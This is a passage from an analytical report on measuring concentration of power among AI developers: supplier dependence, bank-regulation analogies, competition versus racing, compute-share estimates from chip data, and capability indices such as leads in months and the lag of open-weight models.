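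Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, partly because the most connected tenth of firms hold a growing share of the links. But they also report that the effective number of firms is rising, which would mean the HHI is falling. Both can happen when many small firms join a network. Ten equal firms have an HHI of 1,000, and the top tenth, which is one firm, has 10% of the links. If 90 tiny firms join and together take 10% of the links, the HHI falls to about 810, while the top tenth, now ten firms, has 90%. The original firms haven't gained anything over each other. Someone worried about failures needs to know whether the newcomers have a second supplier, and neither figure shows that.

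### What bank regulators measure

Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had to identify the banks whose collapse would bring down others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores large banks on their size, connections with other financial institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard their services would be to replace, with all five categories weighted equally. For most indicators, a bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample. A bank that averages 1.3% or more counts as systemically important and has to hold extra capital.

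Three of these categories carry over to AI fairly directly. Size could be the amount of important work that a model does, and interconnection could be the number of other suppliers that build on it. Regulators measure a bank's connections by how much it owes other institutions and how much they owe it, so a large exposure counts for more than a small one. This is not the case in the network of AI companies. Regulators can measure these amounts because banks must report them, but nobody has comparable reports from the users of AI models.

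Substitutability is the hardest of the three to measure. The Basel method uses a rough proxy, a bank's share of services such as processing payments and holding securities for clients, on the assumption that a large provider is hard to replace. Regulators could test how replaceable an AI model is directly, by asking hospitals or power companies to switch off their main model for an hour and see what still works.

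Averaging the categories is also less suitable for AI. Suppose one developer, Hazel, handles 40% of the emergency calls that a country's hospitals sort with AI, and 90% of that work could move to another model within an hour. A second developer, Larch, handles 10% of the calls, and none of that work could move in less than a month. If Hazel failed, 4% of the calls would still have no model to sort them after an hour, compared with 10% if Larch failed. Multiplying size by the fraction of work that can't move gives the right order, with Larch first, while an average might put Hazel first because it is so much larger.

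Even this assumes that the other developers have enough capacity for everyone who switches. If they have spare computers for only 15% of the country's calls, Hazel's failure leaves 25% of calls unserved, even though almost every hospital has a tested backup. Each hospital could truthfully report that it can switch, even though they couldn't all switch at once.

The type of failure also matters. If a developer goes bankrupt, people who have downloaded its open-weight model can keep using it, but if the model has a hidden flaw, every copy has it, whoever the host is. An outage at a cloud company stops all the models it runs, and a government order can reach every developer in the country. A hospital that uses models from two American developers is well protected against an outage at one of them but poorly protected against an export ban. Measures of dependence should therefore group suppliers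 by whatever could make them fail together, such as a shared model, cloud or government.

Measuring dependence doesn't rely on price, and outsiders can check dependence more easily than most facts about AI developers because customers have much of the information. But measuring it wouldn't have revealed anything about Alder's secret model.

### Whether less concentration is safer

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued in New York on September 17, 2026, that competition in AI mitigates its risks (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). According to an extract from the European Commission, a key focus of her enforcement is stopping large technology companies from using their past dominance to gain power in AI. In June, she had questioned what "mega-powerful companies" with economic, digital and informational power were doing to democracy (MLex, 2026).

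That is a good reason to keep the same few companies from controlling search, messaging and AI, but it doesn't establish that having more developers at the frontier would be safer. Davidson and colleagues argue more specifically that if many groups have powerful AI, each can keep the others in check, and that a government that buys its military systems from several suppliers doesn't depend on any one of them. They advise governments against merging frontier development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. One such risk is that terrorists or rival states get hold of the models, which is easier to prevent when there are fewer places to guard.

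The opposing argument is that competition makes AI less safe by pushing rivals to race. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that intense commercial pressure could lead developers to lower their safety standards one after another. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI lent this some support in September 2026, when they all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of these companies could slow its own work at any time, but that competition has driven part of the progress, and the leaders' proposals depend on other companies slowing down too. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

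Having more developers also creates more chances for a disaster. If each developer with a dangerous model has an independent 2% chance a year of causing one, through theft, carelessness or malice, the annual chance of at least one disaster is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five and 18.3% with ten. But the 2% is unlikely to stay fixed. It could rise with the number of developers if they cut corners to keep up, or be higher for a sole developer that nobody can audit.

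Much of the disagreement is about whether others can defend themselves by having the same capability. They often can when the capability is finding software flaws, because a second developer's model can find a flaw and help repair it before anyone exploits it. But if a model can design a lethal virus, a rival's ability to design another protects nobody, and everyone else who gains that ability adds to the danger. Spreading access is therefore sensible for the first kind of capability but reckless for the second, and a developer's next model may well have both.

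The number of firms is also a poor guide to how hard they race. Two developers whose models are a week apart in capability may race harder than ten spread over three years, even though a market of two has a much higher concentration index. The danger of one developer acting alone depends on how far the leader is ahead of the rest. A small lead means more checks on the leader but also more pressure to race.

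The effect of concentration on failures that spread is less open to dispute. If organizations use several independent models, fewer organizations fail at once, so lower concentration is safer as long as the suppliers don't share a cloud or an underlying model. The risk of being cut off depends more on how many governments could order it than on how many companies supply models. If the June 2026 order had covered all American developers, having ten of them would have protected Europe no better than having two.

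Some people hope to avoid the choice by having developers compete for customers but cooperate on safety. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the day before Ribera spoke, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American developers together to discuss risks. But Felstead worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they too want a structure for safety talks.

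The fear of legal trouble is realistic. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit filed that September claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI down and may have harmed their paying subscribers. According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused to join the push for a slower pace, citing liability and competition. Joint testing would probably be easier to defend in court than a joint pause, because it doesn't stop anyone from selling a better product. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to a pause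 would have to show that their case is different or persuade Congress to change the law.

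## Measuring compute share

Compute, the processing capacity of a developer's AI chips, is the best-known proposed measure of the power to act alone. Even if Alder keeps its model secret, it needs a building full of chips to train or run it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large models need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. A chip's owner can keep others from using it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Officials can count chips and verify the count. A few companies also dominate several steps in chip production, so governments have fewer companies to monitor. The paper is about how governments could follow and influence AI development, but the same properties make it easier to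 measure how much compute each firm has.

Compute limits which models a developer can train and how many copies of them it can run at once. A developer with 100,000 chips has at most 10 million chip-days over 100 days, so it can't train a model that needs 12 million in that time. If each copy of a finished model occupies eight chips, the developer can run 12,500 copies at once. The number of copies affects potential harm as well as sales, since 12,500 copies can search far more hospitals and power companies for software flaws than one copy can.

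### From chips to a share

To calculate a firm's compute share, count its chips of each type, multiply each count by that chip's performance, add up the results and divide by the world total:

compute share = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ)/W.

Here n is the number of chips of one type, r is their performance relative to a reference chip, and W is the same sum for the whole world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses Nvidia's H100 as the reference and calculates r by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66, according to the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A firm with 100,000 of each of these three chips has 396,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). If the world total is 20 million H100e, the firm's share is about 2%.

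Weighting chips by computing power, rather than just counting them, makes a large difference. For example, 300,000 TPUv7s provide about 50% more computing power than 700,000 Trainium2 chips.

### Four kinds of evidence and their errors

No public register records who has which chips, so these figures are all estimates based on chip sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but seldom the number of chips, so Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip types and then by an estimated price for each. These estimates can be checked against totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million chips for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, against Huang's 4 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, it estimated 2.54 million against his 3 million. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, these errors partly cancel,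 and the estimate of Nvidia's total computing power is about 7% too low.

Other companies' chips are harder to count. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. The difference equals about 700,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, although the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%. For most of the database's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

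Company filings help researchers estimate who owns the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, but it doesn't give a figure for each one. Epoch AI divides this revenue using financial analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. This check is loose because capital spending also covers buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

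Electrical capacity is the best evidence of OpenAI's compute. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. How much compute that represents depends on the age of the chips. A megawatt supports about 690 H100 equivalents (H100e) if the chips are H100s, but about 1,210 with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, so 1.9 gigawatts could represent anywhere from 1.3 million to 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling.

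It's also unclear whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility. A facility typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, the estimate falls to just over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the higher figure. But the two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

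AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to sit on the roof of a data center or around the building, where Epoch AI can count the units and their fans in satellite images. TechSpot reports that the resulting estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. The images also don't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry for a site with about 199,000 H100e, lists Google as the owner but labels the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

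### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned a combined 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

Meta had roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The five companies therefore contribute between about 1,160 and 1,470 points to an HHI for ownership, depending on how those three divide the 36%. The smaller owners probably add few points.

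OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no share of ownership, because they rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much each of five American developers used in December 2025, whoever owned the chips. The last column divides these estimates by a world total of 16 million H100e:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
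|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.8% |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. DeepMind's is the widest because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips. Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owned, assumes that about 69% were running, and guesses that 46% of those were used by DeepMind. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The rest of Google's chips are used for cloud customers, including Anthropic, or other Google products.

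The world total is uncertain too, because new chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' combined share is 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Much of the remaining capacity is used to select posts and advertisements for social networks, run smaller developers' models or do other work, such as generating images.

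The HHI depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The five developers contribute only about 325 points to an HHI for all AI computing, but if the total includes only their own 6.1 million H100e, the index is about 2,220. The narrower total is better for comparing what these developers can do now, though it leaves out Chinese developers. The broader total is better for judging who could catch up, since Meta could move chips from advertising to its AI lab without buying more.

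An estimate by use also needs a rule for models that run on someone else's cloud. Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models on computers that OpenAI probably can't redirect to its own research. Epoch AI excludes these computers from OpenAI's total, though including them could raise it by up to about 25%. It counts cloud providers' computers that run Claude as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them. This follows the two companies' accounts, but for safety it would be better to ask who can decide how the computers are used next.

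These estimates all describe the end of 2025, a year in which the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. The company had spent about $6.8 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

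Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. They would probably run into limits on how fast the industry can make chips and build data centers before then.

### When the leading user owns nothing

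Suppose a cloud company, Maple, owns 30% of the world's computing capacity, and four other companies own 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Maple rents half of its capacity to Rowan, a developer that owns no chips. In the last column, Rowan also rents half of what the second and third owners have:

| Firm | By ownership | By use, with Rowan renting from Maple | By use, with Rowan renting from three owners |
|---|---|---|---|
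| Maple | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Second owner | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Third owner | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Fourth owner | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Fifth owner | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rowan | 0% | 15% | 37.5% |
| HHI | 2,250 | 1,800 | about 2,210 |

The first rental splits Maple's 30% into two shares of 15%, which lowers the index by 2 × 15 × 15, or 450 points, the same amount that a merger of two 15% firms would raise it. When Rowan rents from all three owners, the index returns almost to its level by ownership, but the largest firm is now Rowan, which owns no compute.

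SpaceX's rental to Anthropic resembles the first case. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the compute SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. If nothing else had changed, transferring its use to Anthropic would have raised Anthropic's compute to about 1.5 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's to about 0.3 million, without changing any company's share of compute owned.

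### Who has the power when a contract can end

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic could each end that agreement with 90 days' notice. The companies have since signed further deals, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that they now have two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one and from March 2027 on the other, before the capacity meant to replace them is ready.

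Whether the user or the owner of the chips has more power depends on how long the harmful act takes. A developer that wants to search the software of a country's hospitals for flaws might finish within a week, before a 90-day notice runs out. It controls the chips during that week, so a measure based on use is right. If the developer must first spend nine months training the model, the owner can stop it by giving notice, but only if the owner knows what the developer is doing and is willing to lose the rent.

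When the contract ends, the tenant keeps its staff, its methods and the trained model, which it can run on any other chips it can get. The owner gets back only the chips. If other capacity is available, termination disrupts the tenant's work for a few weeks, but when chips are scarce, the tenant may be unable to replace the lost capacity for years. Anthropic has reduced this risk with software that moves its work between four companies' chips, according to Forlini.

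Most of Anthropic's other contracts last much longer. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These commitments don't guarantee supply, and Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Its equipment leases with Broadcom give more protection, because neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

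An analyst could handle this by calculating a developer's share twice, once with all of its current capacity and once without any capacity that an owner could withdraw within a set period. Suppose Maple can withdraw its 15% from Rowan on 90 days' notice, and the other two owners can't withdraw their 22.5% for ten years. Rowan has 37.5% of the world's capacity today, but only 22.5% is secure beyond three months. Most contracts are private, so outsiders could calculate the second figure only for developers that have filed to sell shares or must report to a regulator.

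### Further up the supply chain

The owners of data centers depend on suppliers too, and concentration generally rises further up the chain. The table gives Akimitsu's figures except for AI chips, whose HHI follows from the shipments in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*:

| Layer | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor | 4,174 | 2.4 |
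| AI chips, by computing power shipped in late 2025 | about 4,820 | 2.1 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for chips depends on whether the total includes those from Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers. Nvidia had 65.5% of all the computing power shipped. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, Nvidia's share rises to 89% and the index to about 8,000.

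These monopolists have market power, but the main danger is a halt in supply rather than a high price. Akimitsu argues that most of these inputs make up only a small part of the final cost. If packaging is 3% of the cost of a finished chip, doubling its price raises that cost by only 3%, but if the packaging company stops work, there are no chips to sell. Akimitsu also concludes that antitrust can't do much about these layers, since many are under foreign or state control, and that governments compete over them with export controls and industrial policy instead.

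Monopolizing an input is different from having AI capability. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of leading-edge lithography machines, but it can't use them to find a flaw in a hospital's software. Its monopoly also doesn't show how many others could, because lithography would have an index of 10,000 whether one developer had all the finished chips or fifty had equal shares.

An input monopolist can block growth in computing capacity. If ASML or the packaging company stopped supplying everyone, chips already in data centers would keep working. Each developer would keep roughly the share it had, and rivals would find it harder to catch up with the leader. A supplier has more influence if it can choose between customers. By sending scarce chips to one developer instead of another, Nvidia could help decide who has the strongest model a year later. Input concentration therefore helps identify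 who could slow or steer AI development, while compute share by use shows who could act with AI now.

### What a count of chips leaves out

Two developers with equal fleets can use them very differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. That left about 0.87 million H100e for R&D at the end of the year. Anthropic would have had slightly more, 0.89 million, if it had used 75% of its smaller fleet for R&D. A developer like Alder, with few customers, could have a modest compute share and still do more research than anyone else. The split can also change quickly, because a developer can move chips from serving customers to R&D if it accepts worse service.

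H100-equivalents also measure chip quality imperfectly, because they compare rated peak speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, has nearly the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The two chips count equally, although extra memory can let a developer run a large model on fewer chips. Epoch AI adds that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance. How a developer connects its chips also matters, because training one large model requires them to exchange data constantly. A hundred thousand chips in one data center are better for this than the same number spread over fifty.

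Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s entered China in 2024 despite American export controls. In late 2024, Epoch AI also could not attribute about 38% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory to known chips, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of new restrictions.

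A government's own data centers raise the same problem. Chips the government buys from a large manufacturer appear in the world total, but possibly only under "other" owners. Chips from a small domestic manufacturer may not appear at all.

Hidden capacity of 100,000 H100s hardly changes anyone's share, because it is only 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025. But OpenAI's whole fleet was about that large at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 led the field. If a fixed amount of computing is enough to create a danger, the absolute amount matters more than the share.

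### Effective compute

The most important factor that compute share leaves out is efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites Epoch AI research that found the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). A developer whose methods are eight months ahead can therefore train as good a model as a rival with twice as many chips.

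Effective compute takes account of this by asking how much computing a developer would need to get the same results with a fixed set of baseline methods:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier.

A developer that needs half as much computing as the baseline has a multiplier of 2. Suppose all five American developers used equally efficient methods at the end of 2025, and Anthropic then found a way to halve the computing it needed. Its 1.19 million H100e would do the work of 2.38 million, moving it from third place to first. Its share of the five developers' total would rise from 19% to 33%, while OpenAI's would fall from 28% to 24%. If SpaceXAI had made the discovery instead, it would have moved from fifth place to third, just ahead of Anthropic. These changes would not show up in chip sales, electricity use or satellite images.

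The multiplier is also less stable than the number of chips. Rivals may learn of a new method from a paper or a former employee, and once all of them use it, their shares go back to where they were. A method might also halve the compute needed to train a model without changing the compute needed to run it. The developer could then build a stronger model but not run more copies of it, so an analyst would need separate multipliers for training and for use.

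Effective compute therefore reflects what matters for safety better than a count of chips does, but it lacks the main advantage of raw compute, which is that outsiders can check it. It depends partly on developers' best methods, which they have good reason to keep secret. An outsider could infer the multiplier by comparing the quality of a developer's models with the compute used to train them, but would need to test the models, including unreleased ones.

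## Measuring who holds frontier capability

Capability scores have no natural zero. If an analyst uses them to calculate each developer's share of capability, as a competition authority calculates market shares from sales, the shares will depend on where the analyst sets the zero.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. In an October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166. Anthropic's share of the three scores' total is 34%, but that share depends on where Epoch AI starts the scale. If the scale started 150 points higher, the same models would score 24, 19 and 16, and Anthropic's share would be 41%.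 If it started 160 points higher, Anthropic's share would be 48%.

Some measures do have a true zero. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could. That ratio is meaningful, but a developer's share of the total task length isn't, because two developers whose models can each do a six-hour task can't combine them to do a twelve-hour one.

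### How the index combines different tests

Any single test is useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

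expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

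Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model.

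These two values are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to water's freezing and boiling points. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", but the gap between two models is easier to interpret. For example, on a benchmark where GPT-6 Astra scores 50%, Fable 5.2 should score about 60% if the slope is 0.08 and 74% if it is 0.21.

Even the size of the gaps between scores depends on the statistical model. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.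 No single scale can fit both patterns, so the project uses four. Two developers whose models tie on the ECI may therefore be good at different things.

### The lead in months

One way to avoid the missing zero is to convert a gap into time. If the best developer's top model scores C₁, the next developer's scores C₂, and the frontier rises by g points a year, then

lead in months = 12 × (C₁ − C₂)/g.

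The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was equivalent to 4.3 months of progress (12 × 5/14). But eight days after Fable 5.2's release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly tied with it at the top of the index.

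The five-point gap was probably real, since Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, with only about three points between their scores. OpenAI closed the gap, presumably because it had almost finished GPT-6.2 Astra when Fable 5.2 came out. The 4.3 months that the frontier usually takes to rise by five points is a poor forecast of when a particular competitor will release its next model.

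The result also depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and the frontier rose 11.5 points between then and Fable 5.2's release five months later, or about 27 points a year. At that rate, a five-point lead equals only 2.2 months of progress.

A look-back measure counts the lead from the date the leader first reached the second developer's best score, so it needs no growth rate. On November 9, this would have given Anthropic almost no lead, because it had not clearly passed 169 before that day. The lead would then have grown by a day each day until OpenAI released something better. The same event can therefore produce a lead of four months by extrapolation, almost nothing by looking back, and eight days in hindsight. For safety, the extrapolated figure is the most useful on the day itself because it reflects the size of the leader's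 advantage, but analysts should report the gap in points with it.

### How many developers are close behind

A lead over the second developer doesn't show how many others could check the leader. A simple count does:

developers within gap d = number of developers whose best model scores at least C₁ − d.

Epoch AI's scores for the start of August 2026, when Fable 5 was still the best model, give these counts, including the leader:

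| Gap in points | Time at 14 points a year | Developers within the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 months | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| 7 | 6 months | 4 (also Moonshot and Alibaba) |
| 10.5 | 9 months | 9 (also Google, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai) |
| 14 | 12 months | 10 (also Thinking Machines) |

Someone could use the same data to argue that the frontier has two developers or that it has ten. The choice of gap should therefore depend on the harm in question. If defenders need three months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, a developer nine months behind is no help to them. The counts are also uncertain near each boundary. Z.ai falls within nine months by less than a tenth of a point, but the 90% interval for a typical frontier model extends two or three points either way.

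The number of developers within 3.5 points of the leader can change quickly. It was two in August and at least three in October, when Google came close. Anthropic was the only one on November 9, but OpenAI had rejoined it by November 17. No developer's underlying ability to build models can have changed that much in a week, so an average over several months is more informative than the count on any one day.

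### Tasks that only one developer's models can do

The power to act alone depends on tasks that nobody else can do, which suggests a more direct measure:

exclusive fraction = tasks that only this developer's models can do ÷ all tasks tested.

Published averages usually aren't enough to calculate the share of tasks that only one developer's model can do. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. If Fable 5.2 can do every project that Astra can, about 20% of the projects are exclusive to Fable 5.2. If the two succeed on entirely different projects, 41% are exclusive to Fable 5.2 and 21% to Astra. Fable 5.2's exclusive share is therefore between about 20% and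 41%, or lower if a third developer's model can do some of the same projects. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra.

Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high, but that doesn't make it twice as capable. A five-point gap on the ECI would produce the same difference on a benchmark with a slope of about 0.19, which is less steep than ARC-AGI. On other tasks, the two companies' models were already level before GPT-6.2 Astra. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work from their own organization, such as graphic design and research planning. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, even though Astra was almost certainly ahead on the ECI. With only 11 tasks, though, the test could easily have missed a small difference.

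Chance can make a task look exclusive to one developer's model. Suppose two equally good models each have a 20% chance of completing any task. If each model tries every task once, the first will succeed where the second fails on 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of them. An analyst would conclude that about one task in six was exclusive to the first developer, when none was. Analysts can avoid this error by running each model on each task many times and counting the model as able to do the task only if its success rate is above a set threshold, such as 50%.

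The choice of tasks matters as much as the statistics. A developer could have an exclusive fraction of 20% on freelance projects without being able to hurt anyone, while Alder's might be only 1% but include the ability to find flaws in hospital software. A metric meant to assess safety therefore needs a list of dangerous tasks, and probably of the tasks needed to defend against them.

### Capability multiplied by copies

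A model's effect also depends on how many copies its developer can run, which is limited by compute. Multiplying an ECI score by the number of copies would bring back the problem of the missing zero, so it is better to count completed tasks. If a developer runs n copies, each attempt takes t hours, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then

successes per hour = n × p/t.

Suppose Alder runs 12,500 copies of its secret model and Birch runs 50,000 copies of a weaker one. Each copy looks for software flaws and takes an hour per attempt. Alder's attempts succeed 40% of the time and Birch's 5%, so Alder finds 5,000 flaws an hour and Birch finds 2,500. Alder has a fifth of the copies but two-thirds of the successes. A share makes sense here because successes have a true zero and can be added up, provided that the copies aren't finding the same flaws.

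Running many copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower ability when one success is enough and failures do little harm. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. But if the model can't do the task at all, running more copies doesn't help, and the only developer whose model can do it holds the entire share of that capability, even if it runs a single copy.

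Growth in computing capacity may understate growth in the number of AI agents the world can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Those models may fail at the tasks that matter most for safety, so the number of agents is of little use without their success rate on those tasks.

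### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models is how long a capability remains exclusive to the leading closed models. Once an open-weight model has the capability, anyone with suitable computers can use it, and no developer can withhold it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the look-back method to another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, at the level of Fable 5. A country that refused to rely on Chinese models would therefore lag by about six months rather than three.

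Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It used a generous definition, counting an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it did better in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the calculation. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The same data give a lag of almost seven months if it is measured as the time needed to cover the average gap of 8 points at 14 points a year. Mozilla's estimate from METR's data is 4.4 months.

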